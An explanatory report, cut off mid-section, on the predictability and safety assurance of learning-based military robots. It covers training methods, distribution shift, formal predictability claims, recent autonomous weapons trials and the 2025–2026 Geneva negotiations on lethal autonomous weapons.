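# Predictability and safety assurance of learning-based military robots

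## Learning-based military robots and the uncertainty they face

A learning-based military robot is a drone, boat, ground vehicle or aircraft whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, rather than entirely from hand-written rules. The parts trained this way are its learned components. Armed forces want them because nobody knows how to write good rules for some tasks, such as telling a bush from a boulder in a camera image. However, nobody can tell from the finished software what it will do in a situation that its training did not cover. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, calls the machine learning techniques in wide use "inherently unpredictable", while military applications need predictable behaviour. Safety assurance is the work of gathering enough evidence to trust a particular robot for a particular use despite this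 unpredictability.

Because a military robot may be a weapon, safety has a narrower meaning here than usual. It means avoiding harm that the people who sent the robot did not intend: civilian deaths, fire on their own side, collisions, and loss of the vehicle. Even an unarmed supply vehicle can run over a soldier walking beside it. Users of a one-way attack drone expect to lose it, so its loss counts as harm only when it hits nothing or hits the wrong thing.

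### From sensor to wheel

In spring 2026, two ULTRA uncrewed ground vehicles took part in an American-led exercise in the Moroccan Sahara. Their maker, Overland AI (2026), reports that they got past berms, tank walls, anti-vehicle ditches and minefields. Seck (2026) reports in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* that the US Marine Corps ordered "about a dozen" autonomous vehicles from the company in June for $20 million, starting with resupply.

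Suppose a military vehicle has to carry water and ammunition across eight kilometres of desert with nobody steering. Companies build the software differently, but a common design has four stages. Sensing produces a stream of numbers from cameras, a laser rangefinder (lidar), a satellite-navigation receiver, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Perception turns these numbers into a description of the surroundings. A neural network labels each patch of the camera image (track, rock, scrub, ditch, person), and the software combines the labels with the lidar distances into a map of small squares, each with a penalty for driving over it. Planning searches the map for the route to the next waypoint with the lowest total penalty. Control converts the route into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects them as the vehicle slips and bounces.

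In this design, perception is learned and the rest is mostly hand-written code, though some developers also use learned planners and controllers. An error in perception can have serious effects even when the other components work correctly. If the network labels a shaded ditch as flat ground, the planner will correctly calculate from that label that the best route runs through the ditch, and the controller will follow that route accurately.

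Some developers do away with the stages. Scout AI (2025), a Californian start-up, describes the Fury software it is due to install on the US Army's Infantry Squad Vehicles as "fully learned" and camera-only. Fury is a vision-language-action model, which takes in video of the surroundings and a written instruction and outputs the robot's commands directly, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does. When a single network is the whole policy, it may have no intermediate map for an inspector to examine.

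### How a component learns

Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to improve a score. The kinds of learning differ in where that score comes from.

In supervised learning, people supply examples together with the right answers. For the perception network these are N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and training looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty small:

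(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x, and ℓ is the penalty when that output differs from the label. Each term refers to one of the N examples, so the formula does not account for images that nobody collected.

Imitation learning applies the same method to actions. A person drives while the vehicle records camera images and the matching steering commands, and developers train the network to reproduce those commands. Nobody has to label rocks in the images, but the network trains only on situations that a competent driver gets into. Developers build vision-language-action models in a related way, by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on instructions matched with video and robot telemetry. Scout AI's chief technology officer, Collin Otis, speaks of training on "human-level behavior" in a company text published by Soldier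 Systems Daily.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts and collects a reward r at each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ r_t]. A supply vehicle might gain points for progress and lose them for tipping over. A real vehicle would tip over many times before it learned, so developers do most of this training in simulation. Centaur, an air-combat program from the defence company Helsing, learned by playing against itself in thousands of simultaneous runs. Army Recognition gives a total of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, or about 57 years of continuous flight. Centaur spent those hours among programmed radars, weather and opponents, so the total is weak evidence that its experience was varied.

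Developers commonly freeze a model's parameters before they deliver the robot. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input (unless its designers add randomness), so testers can examine the model that soldiers will use. A model that keeps learning in the field might adapt to snow without its developer's help, but its test results would then describe an earlier version. DARPA notes that current assurance methods assume a system does not learn after deployment. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2017) concluded that a learning system would need periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depend on its experience. Frozen models also need some retesting, because developers send out updates, and an updated model can behave differently from the version that passed the tests.

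### Operating conditions and the closed loop

A claim that a robot is safe means little unless it specifies the conditions. Engineers write down the range of terrain, weather, targets, signals and tasks for which they designed a system, and call this its operational design domain, or operating conditions. For the supply vehicle, these might be desert tracks and open ground, slopes below 20 degrees, daylight, visibility above 100 metres, no civilian traffic, and available satellite navigation. A tester can vary each condition, and a commander can check each one before sending the vehicle out. By contrast, Seck reports that Overland AI's chief executive, Byron Boots, told reporters the company's vehicles can cross "a very wide range of different terrain". That may well be true, but it does not state operating conditions because it names no terrain that would fall outside them.

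Armies also move their robots between environments. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports plans to test supply robots for the far north at Camp Ripley in Minnesota. Snow hides ditches, covers tracks and changes how tyres grip. It would be a distribution shift for a network trained only on sand, meaning that the situations met in use would differ statistically from the training data.

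What makes this worse for robots than for, say, a program that sorts photographs is the closed loop, the cycle in which a robot's actions change what it senses next. In symbols:

o_t = h(s_t, v_t),  a_t = π(o_t),  s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, w_t)

The state s_t covers the vehicle and its surroundings at step t. The sensors turn this state into an observation o_t, with some noise v_t, and the policy π turns the observation into an action a_t. The action, together with disturbances w_t such as a loose stone, produces the next state. An error can therefore affect later steps, unlike an error in sorting photographs, which affects only one photograph. If the supply vehicle steers a little too far left, its next image shows the track from the left edge. Few training drives contain that view, so the next steering command is more likely to be wrong too.

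A vehicle whose network is right on 99% of images will not necessarily complete 99% of its journeys. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images in an hour's drive, and a 1% error rate means 360 errors. These might all be harmless, but thirty in a row at the edge of a ditch could cause the vehicle to drive into it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and noise in what a robot senses. For example, dust behind a truck scatters the lidar beam, so ten measurements of the distance to one rock give ten different results. More training data will not make the readings agree. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a network trained only in the desert encounters a frozen lake under snow. In this case, more data would help.

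For a predicted quantity y, such as the grip of the ground ahead, and an input x, the total variance splits into the two parts:

Var(y|x) = E_θ[Var(y|x,θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|x,θ])

The averages are over all the parameter settings θ that are plausible given the training data. The term before the plus sign is the aleatoric part, the scatter that would remain if θ were known exactly. The term after it is the epistemic part, which measures how far the plausible networks disagree. The networks will mostly agree on sand but may disagree on the frozen lake, where they could also all agree and be wrong.

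The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A vehicle can cope with noise by averaging several readings, slowing down or leaving a wider margin, but averaging more pictures of the lake will not help. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of the above", so it divides its score among the labels it has and may give "flat ground" a high share. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the British-American defence research programme DAIS, describes networks trained to estimate how much evidence they have for each answer. These networks could detect inputs unlike those in training, known as out-of-distribution inputs, and accuracy rose when the system deferred its most uncertain decisions. The research used simulated and academic data, and DAIS acknowledges that the method still needs relevant military data sets.

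### What war adds

Civilian self-driving cars face noise, ignorance and closed loops too. They do not normally face an opponent who changes the environment on purpose. Write a robot's overall failure rate as

F = Σ p(x) q(x)

where p(x) is how often situation x comes up and q(x) is the chance of failure in it. A car company can estimate F by driving a great many miles, on the assumption that tomorrow's p will look like today's. That is roughly fair, since the weather does not search for weak spots. An enemy who finds out that the supply vehicle misreads some kind of obstacle will build more of that obstacle. The rare x becomes a common one, and F goes up although nothing about the robot has changed. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Ilachinski quotes, already required weapons to work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". In his judgement the testing practice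 of 2017 was not up to the directive's demands.

Data are also scarcer for military robots than for cars, because an army cannot film the next war the way a car company can film the roads its cars will use. Allies also restrict what they share, which DAIS gives as a reason why epistemic uncertainty may be high in coalition operations. Developers then train on the data they have, which may not match combat conditions. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* retells an old story about dogs that the Soviet army trained to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers practised with Soviet tanks, and the dogs' first use in combat ended disastrously.

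On many Ukrainian drones with AI guidance, a human picks the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which was reporting on research by the analyst Kateryna Bondar. The software takes over because radio jamming near the front cuts the link to the pilot, which makes a purely remote-controlled drone crash. This is a sensible use of a learned component, but the component takes over just when no human can correct it. Loss of satellite navigation causes a similar problem on the ground. The supply vehicle then has to estimate its position from wheel turns, gyroscopes and camera images, and small errors add up with distance.

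A self-driving car can often pull over when the situation is unclear, but stopping can be dangerous for a military robot. A supply vehicle that stops in the open under enemy drones may be destroyed along with its load, and one that stops in a cleared lane through a minefield blocks everyone behind it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Reducing one of the listed harms can therefore increase another, since stopping to spare a bystander may lead to the loss of the vehicle or of the soldiers waiting for its ammunition.

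### What is in service and on trial

Most of the learned components used in combat in 2025 and 2026 do narrow jobs. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists target recognition, tracking and navigation over the last stretch, and adds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, also from CSIS, describes a simple add-on module with a camera and a chip that turns an ordinary first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera) into an AI-enabled one.

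Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, Breaking Defense counts only 10,000 that definitely used AI guidance, about half of one percent. That share is out of date. Trench Art, a newsletter, reports that AI guidance reached short-range attack drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, also reports AI guidance on interceptor drones, and ground vehicles with software that detects enemy soldiers and equipment.

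Projects outside Ukraine are more ambitious, and the evidence comes from trials. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur flew its Gripen E fighter three times in May and June 2025, manoeuvring the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and cueing the pilot to fire. A safety pilot stood by, according to Airframer, and on the last flight the testers varied speeds, angles and starting positions. This is a limited but real check on whether skills learned in a simulator carry over to flight.

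The US Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft are harder to classify as learning-based. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one of them, a YFQ-44A, and its onboard software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that on an earlier flight the same type switched between two companies' autonomy software in the air. Another type, the YFQ-42A, has fired a missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). These reports do not establish how much of the software is learned, because hand-written code can also turn an order into a manoeuvre, and "autonomous" in an announcement does not mean "trained on data". The same caution applies to the Marine Corps vehicles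 and to the heavy supply trucks for which the US Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics, with prototypes due by mid-fiscal 2027 according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

### The Scout AI demonstration

Scout AI's February 2026 demonstration was more ambitious because learned models did the planning as well as the perception. Jacobs describes the steps in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on board a ground vehicle and several drones. Those smaller models sent commands to the driving and flight software, which Scout AI's Fury system does not replace, according to New Atlas. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released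 the drones, one of which flew at an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge.

It is less clear how much the humans did. Scout AI (2026) said at the time that the commander approved the plan before it began and that an operator stayed in the loop to supervise. Jacobs writes that the strike ran without real-time human intervention. By April, when it announced a funding round, Scout AI (2026) was calling it a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". These accounts are consistent if a person approved the plan and watched without intervening. But the company says that Fury also adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and Fury redirected the other machines once a drone had identified the truck. The initial approval covers such changes only to the extent that someone set limits on them in advance. The company says that the software enforces constraints on timing, mission phases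 and authority to act.

A film of one success also gives almost no information about the failure rate, since a system that fails nineteen times in twenty could still be filmed succeeding once. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States needs this kind of work to stay competitive, but also that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

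## What it means for a robot to be predictable

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define an AI system as predictable to the degree that one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, so a supply vehicle that brakes at every shadow is quite predictable. It concerns whether people can foresee an outcome, and they may fail to foresee one even if it follows logically from the way the system works.

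In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) starts from a similar idea, that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. He distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs in given conditions, including conditions that differ from training and testing. Operational predictability is how well a system's users can foresee what it will do in a particular mission.

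These accounts are compatible, but the answer to the question that Taddeo and colleagues ask can depend on who answers it. A developer with three years of test logs may know that the vehicle slows down on loose gravel, while a lieutenant who has just received it does not. A better manual might help the lieutenant where retraining the network would not, but no manual will help if the network behaves erratically on gravel. Any useful autonomous robot also has some operational unpredictability, because armies send such robots to places where nobody can foresee what they will meet.

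### A formal version

UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the article that introduced Holland Michel's study, complained of a lack of clarity about how to measure or enforce thresholds of predictability. Measurement needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Here is a usable one:

P(B ∈ S | e) ≥ 1 − δ  for every e in E

E is a set of conditions, B is the robot's behaviour on one mission, S is the set of behaviours users have been told to expect, and δ is the chance that B falls outside S. For the supply vehicle, E could be the operating conditions given earlier, δ could be one in a thousand, and S could be "stays within five metres of the planned route, keeps below 20 km/h, and either arrives or stops".

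The claim is uninformative if S is large enough. A developer can promise δ = 0 by including in S everything the vehicle could physically do. One robot is more predictable than another if its claim holds for a larger E, a smaller S or a smaller δ. Developers can often improve one of these by making another worse, for example by widening the five metres to fifty.

The words "for every e" matter a great deal in war. Suppose the vehicle always leaves its route in ground fog, which occurs on one day in 2,000. Its failure rate averaged over all days is below one in a thousand, but an enemy who learns that it fails in fog can wait for fog.

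δ also needs a unit. At one failure per thousand journeys, a unit that makes 200 journeys has an 18% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), if the failures are independent. They may not be. Vehicles that run the same network can all go wrong on the same morning.

So far this describes technical predictability. For operational predictability the commander must also know the claim, and must be able to tell whether today's conditions belong to E. If she is only 90% sure that they do, what she can count on is

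P(B ∈ S) ≥ P(e ∈ E) × (1 − δ) = 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.90

The developer could spend years reducing δ to one in a million, but her figure would hardly change. A distribution shift can move a robot outside E without any sign a soldier would notice.

### Determinism, reliability, robustness and understandability

People often conflate predictability with other properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists it as one dimension of "transparency", along with reliability, explainability and understandability. A robot can have one of these properties without the others, and an army that has evidence for one may have none for the others.

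A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, as a neural network with frozen weights normally does. An investigator can therefore replay the recorded images after a crash and reproduce the mistake. Determinism helps much less with forecasting, because the images a robot will receive are not known in advance. A robot can also be both random and predictable. If a patrol drone picks one of six approved routes at random, people who know the routes can predict that it will fly one of them, but not which one.

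Reliability is how dependably a robot does its job. The vehicle that brakes at shadows is predictable but unreliable. An interceptor drone that hits its target every time, by a path nobody expected, is reliable but hard for nearby helicopter crews to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, a paper that proposes predictability as a research field, argues that it should take priority over performance. For example, one vehicle might complete 95% of its journeys and fail at random, while another completes 85% and fails only in fog. A commander who can wait for clear weather should prefer the second vehicle, since it always arrives on clear days. If the ammunition has to arrive tonight whatever the weather, she may prefer the first.

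Robustness means that performance stays good when conditions change. It overlaps with technical predictability, which also covers unfamiliar conditions, but the two differ because a robot can fail predictably. A vehicle that halts whenever dust covers its lens is not robust to dust, but the soldiers behind it know what to expect.

A system is understandable if people can explain why it behaves as it does, which is different from being able to predict what it will do. A driver may know that his truck pulls to the left in the wet without knowing the reason, and a meteorologist who understands thunderstorms still cannot say which field the hail will hit. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a legal commentary, raises the question of whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of war, discriminating means telling military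 targets from civilians and their property. Under the definition above, an unexplained process could qualify if there were good evidence that its strikes stayed within a lawful S for every condition in E. A sound explanation would still be useful because it might give a reason to expect the same behaviour in untested conditions.

### Paths, sets of paths and effects

A prediction can describe a robot's behaviour in more or less detail. The most detailed prediction gives the exact path. Soldiers unloading a vehicle as it backs towards them need something close to this, and so does a drone landing on a moving boat.

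For most decisions, it is enough to know the set of paths a robot could take. Engineers call the places it could get to within a given time its reachable set, and a commander who knows this set can close a road or keep helicopters out of a block of airspace. Engineers can calculate a reachable set from the robot's physical limits alone. A one-way drone that flies at 20 metres a second for ten minutes can end up anywhere within 12 kilometres in still air, an area of about 450 square kilometres. This prediction is dependable, but the area is too big for it to be of much use. A boundary programmed into the software makes the area smaller, but the prediction then depends on the drone's estimate of its own position.

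For an attack, the most important effects to predict are what the weapon will damage and whom it will hurt. An officer weighing an attack needs to know what a drone might strike and how far the fragments will fly, not whether it will pass to the left or right of a water tower. These effects are sometimes easier to predict than the path, as when a drone with a small charge searches for a ship in empty sea. They can also be harder to predict, as when a missile follows its planned path to the metre but hits a building that a family moved into the night before.

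### Some hard cases

A robot controlled by a deterministic network can behave in ways that nobody can anticipate. Tiny differences in what its camera sees can lead to different steering commands, and the closed loop can magnify them. If the gap between two possible positions doubles every second, one centimetre becomes about ten metres after ten seconds. Computing the exact path from exact starting conditions would be straightforward, but nobody can measure those conditions well enough. The robot may still be predictable in the sense that matters, with S as the cleared lane, if other software stops it whenever it nears the lane's edge.

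A weapon can have unpredictable effects without a learned component, or even a computer. A landmine has a simple mechanism, since enough weight on the plate sets it off. We can predict with high confidence that a well-made mine will explode only under that weight, at the spot where soldiers laid it. But we cannot predict whether it will injure only enemy soldiers, because nobody knows who will walk there.

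The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says that once someone activates an autonomous weapon, its user cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. That description would also fit the mine, and it is true of every weapon that selects its own targets, including a ship's automatic gun that fires on incoming missiles. The ICRC does not want to prohibit all of these, so "unpredictable" has to mean more than "the user does not know the exact target" if it is to identify the weapons that nobody should use.

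A robot can be technically predictable but operationally unpredictable, meaning that its developer can predict what it will do but the commander cannot. For example, the developer may have established that a vehicle is safe when visibility exceeds 100 metres, but the unit may have no instrument for measuring visibility, or may not have been told that a software update changed the limit. Conversely, a sergeant who has worked beside a vehicle for a year may predict its behaviour better than the engineers who built it, at least until the unit moves somewhere new.

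The last case is a manoeuvre meant to surprise only the enemy. An autonomous fighter that always broke left would soon be shot down, so its designers may want it to choose among turns that an opponent cannot guess. The pilots flying alongside do not need to guess the turn if they know it will never bring the aircraft within 500 metres of them. Both sides face the same random choice, but only the friendly pilots know S. Predictability therefore depends on what the observer knows, and a report that calls a robot "predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies the observer. However, an enemy who discovers the 500-metre rule can exploit it.

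### The argument for prohibition

Campaigners and many governments want to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war requires attackers to limit the effects of their attacks.
2. To limit effects, attackers must be able to foresee them.
3. Some weapons with learned components prevent attackers from foreseeing the effects well enough.
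4. Attackers may therefore not use those weapons.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, obliges parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects" (*Autonomous weapons*). The prohibition would cover weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that at a UN General Assembly meeting in May 2025, most of the states calling for a treaty wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems.

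The ICRC does not think that such a prohibition would be enough. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It reasons that a tank remains a military target, while a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. Even a network that recognises buses perfectly would not detect that change.

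Critics dispute each step of the argument. Governments in Geneva broadly accept that the law limits the effects of attacks, but they disagree about how far their obligations go. The law does not forbid all harm to civilians, so it cannot require certainty that none will occur. In a statement that the UN transcribed in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that Türkiye reads the draft rules containing the word "must" as restating existing obligations, which bind each state only as far as that state has accepted them. The delegate noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that spells out many of the rules on protecting civilians.

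Another objection to requiring foresight is that armies have always fought with weapons and soldiers they could not fully predict. The law permits them to fire shells, which scatter, and to send soldiers into a village, although a general cannot foresee what each one will do.

Gunners have fired the same kind of shell thousands of times and can say what share will land within a given distance of the aiming point. The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, and they can estimate δ. When a network operates outside the conditions it was trained for, the uncertainty is epistemic, and it may be impossible to estimate δ. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable" and contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable.

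The comparison with soldiers, who are also unpredictable, is harder to dismiss. The usual answer is that a soldier has personal legal duties, can hold fire on seeing a child, and can be tried for failing to do so. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, likewise states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". But a trial cannot undo the deaths, and if good evidence showed that a robot harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same conditions, it would be strange to prohibit it for being unpredictable. Russia claims benefits of this kind, though its delegate offered no evidence for them in the September session covered by the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting.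 The comparison is a reason not to demand near-perfect predictability from robots alone, but it does not support using a weapon when nobody can estimate the probability of what it will do.

An attacker can also limit a robot's effects without foreseeing its behaviour, by using a small charge or a short-lived battery, or by attacking only in empty sea. This is a valid objection to the claim that the attacker must foresee the robot's behaviour, but the attacker must still foresee its effects. The ICRC's proposal also concerns effects, and the GGE's draft lists several ways to contain them: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

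Some learned weapons may plausibly prevent their users from foreseeing what they will do, but this depends on the circumstances of use. The same network might be predictable against tanks in open desert but unpredictable in a farming town full of tractors. The argument therefore supports banning certain uses more readily than banning a type of weapon. Supporters of a ban on building the weapon would have to show that it has no realistic lawful use, or that armies would not keep to the lawful uses. Outsiders would also struggle to settle a disputed case, because states rarely publish their test results and have not agreed on how predictable a weapon must be.

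The United States and Russia are among the states that argue existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Their argument has some merit, because if states' existing duties already make the use of unpredictable weapons illegal, a new treaty looks redundant. The UN and the ICRC reply, in a joint appeal reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), that without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. Peter Maurer, as president of the ICRC, wanted new rules to clarify the existing ones and to add to them, partly for ethical reasons. The reply works only if the new rules are more precise than the old, because a treaty that merely repeated the duty to limit effects would leave every government free to decide that its own weapons were predictable enough.

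### The negotiations in Geneva

States negotiate these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026, the convention's expert group, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements" of a possible instrument.

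The draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through learning in the field. It did not contain the words "predictable" and "reliable", which had been added by July 2026. The ICRC describes the July draft as keeping the prohibition, in paragraph 32, and requiring, in paragraph 39(c), that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and required states to test the weapons in realistic and variable environments.

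These additions lasted about two months. On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft and acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in paragraph 39 were agreed in the law of war or had a shared interpretation (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another machine transcript). He kept the paragraph and tried to clarify the terms. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapons to a requirement that they be able to understand them, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

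The group adopted its report a day later, after further changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

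In den Bosch, summarising the adopted text for the UN preparatory meeting, said that the text's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. The text probably also keeps the prohibition in paragraph 32. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and Türkiye's delegate still named that paragraph among the "must" provisions a few hours before the group adopted the report.

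In Holland Michel's terms, the states deleted a demand for technical predictability and kept something closer to operational predictability. The remaining requirement still logically excludes weapons that behave erratically, since nobody can anticipate their effects. But the deleted words would have given testers and military lawyers a property of the machine to examine, and a commander's belief that she understands the effects is much harder to check. Even the July wording did not define "adequately".

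The treaty's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. AP reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

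The expert group will now develop the instrument and make recommendations on its legal nature. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missing mandate and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can also keep the word "predictable" out of the next text.

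## Why learned behaviour changes outside the training conditions

Developers train and test a learned component on examples from some distribution P_train(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its right answer y. On a mission the component meets situations from another distribution, P_use(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Training achieves a low average penalty over P_train. If P_use differs from P_train, the average penalty over P_use may be much higher, even though the software has not changed.

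### Three kinds of shift

We can factor a joint distribution P(x, y) as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds and gives civilian examples.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for each input, P(y|x), stays the same. When the supply vehicle moves from the Sahara to the snow of Minnesota, its camera produces images that rarely occurred in training, though the vehicle should still recognise a ditch as a ditch. Faults in the robot can also cause a shift, even on a familiar road. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, and software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives it in Fahrenheit.

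In a label shift, the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Suppose a drone's network flags 95% of tanks as tanks, and also 2% of tractors. If half the vehicles in the test set are tanks, nearly 98% of its alarms are correct. Over farmland where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the share of correct alarms is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

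Tractors now cause two in three alarms, although the network recognises each type of vehicle just as well as it did in the test. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance of a new class, such as a new type of vehicle, as a label shift.

In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), changes. If an army captures twenty enemy trucks and starts driving them, a picture of one of those trucks no longer shows an enemy. Similarly, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians later in the day. More pictures of the trucks or buses would not help, because the pictures do not show who is using them.

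Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to compare with, so Hodge and colleagues describe a different way to classify shifts for it. A sensory shift, such as nightfall, changes what the robot observes. In the notation of the closed loop, it changes h, the function from state to observation. A semantic shift, such as a loss of tyre grip, changes how the world responds to the robot's actions. It changes g, the function from state and action to the next state. Changes in g are sometimes harder to notice. For example, ice can look like wet tarmac until the vehicle brakes.

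A robot can encounter inputs unlike its training data without leaving its stated operating conditions. "Desert tracks in daylight" includes the hour after dawn, but if the drivers recorded all their training runs around midday, the network has never processed long shadows. A commander who checks the list of conditions will find that it covers this hour, so the check will not reveal the gap in the training data.

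### Incidental features

A network can lower its penalty by using any feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data, even one unrelated to the task. If most training pictures of tanks show them in open fields, the network can score well by recognising fields. It will pass a test drawn from the same pictures, and the mistake will appear only when it misses a tank in a village or takes a tractor in a field for a tank.

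In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of reliance in vision-language-action models, the type of policy that Scout AI's Fury software uses. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm is given written instructions to move household objects. The standard LIBERO test hardly differs from the training tasks, and the policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before.

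The policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had apparently learned where the bottle usually is rather than how to find it. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar disregard for instructions in the policy OpenVLA-OFT. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks but much worse on tasks with several stages. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene, the policy tended to fetch the original one, and success fell almost to zero. A policy can ignore the instruction and still succeed in training wherever the scene alone shows what the task is. This would be dangerous in a military robot, because an officer who redirects it to a new objective expects it to follow the new instruction.

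### How errors compound

A robot operating in a closed loop can cause its own distribution shift, as the supply vehicle does when it steers a little too far left. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how much this can worsen the performance of a policy trained by imitation.

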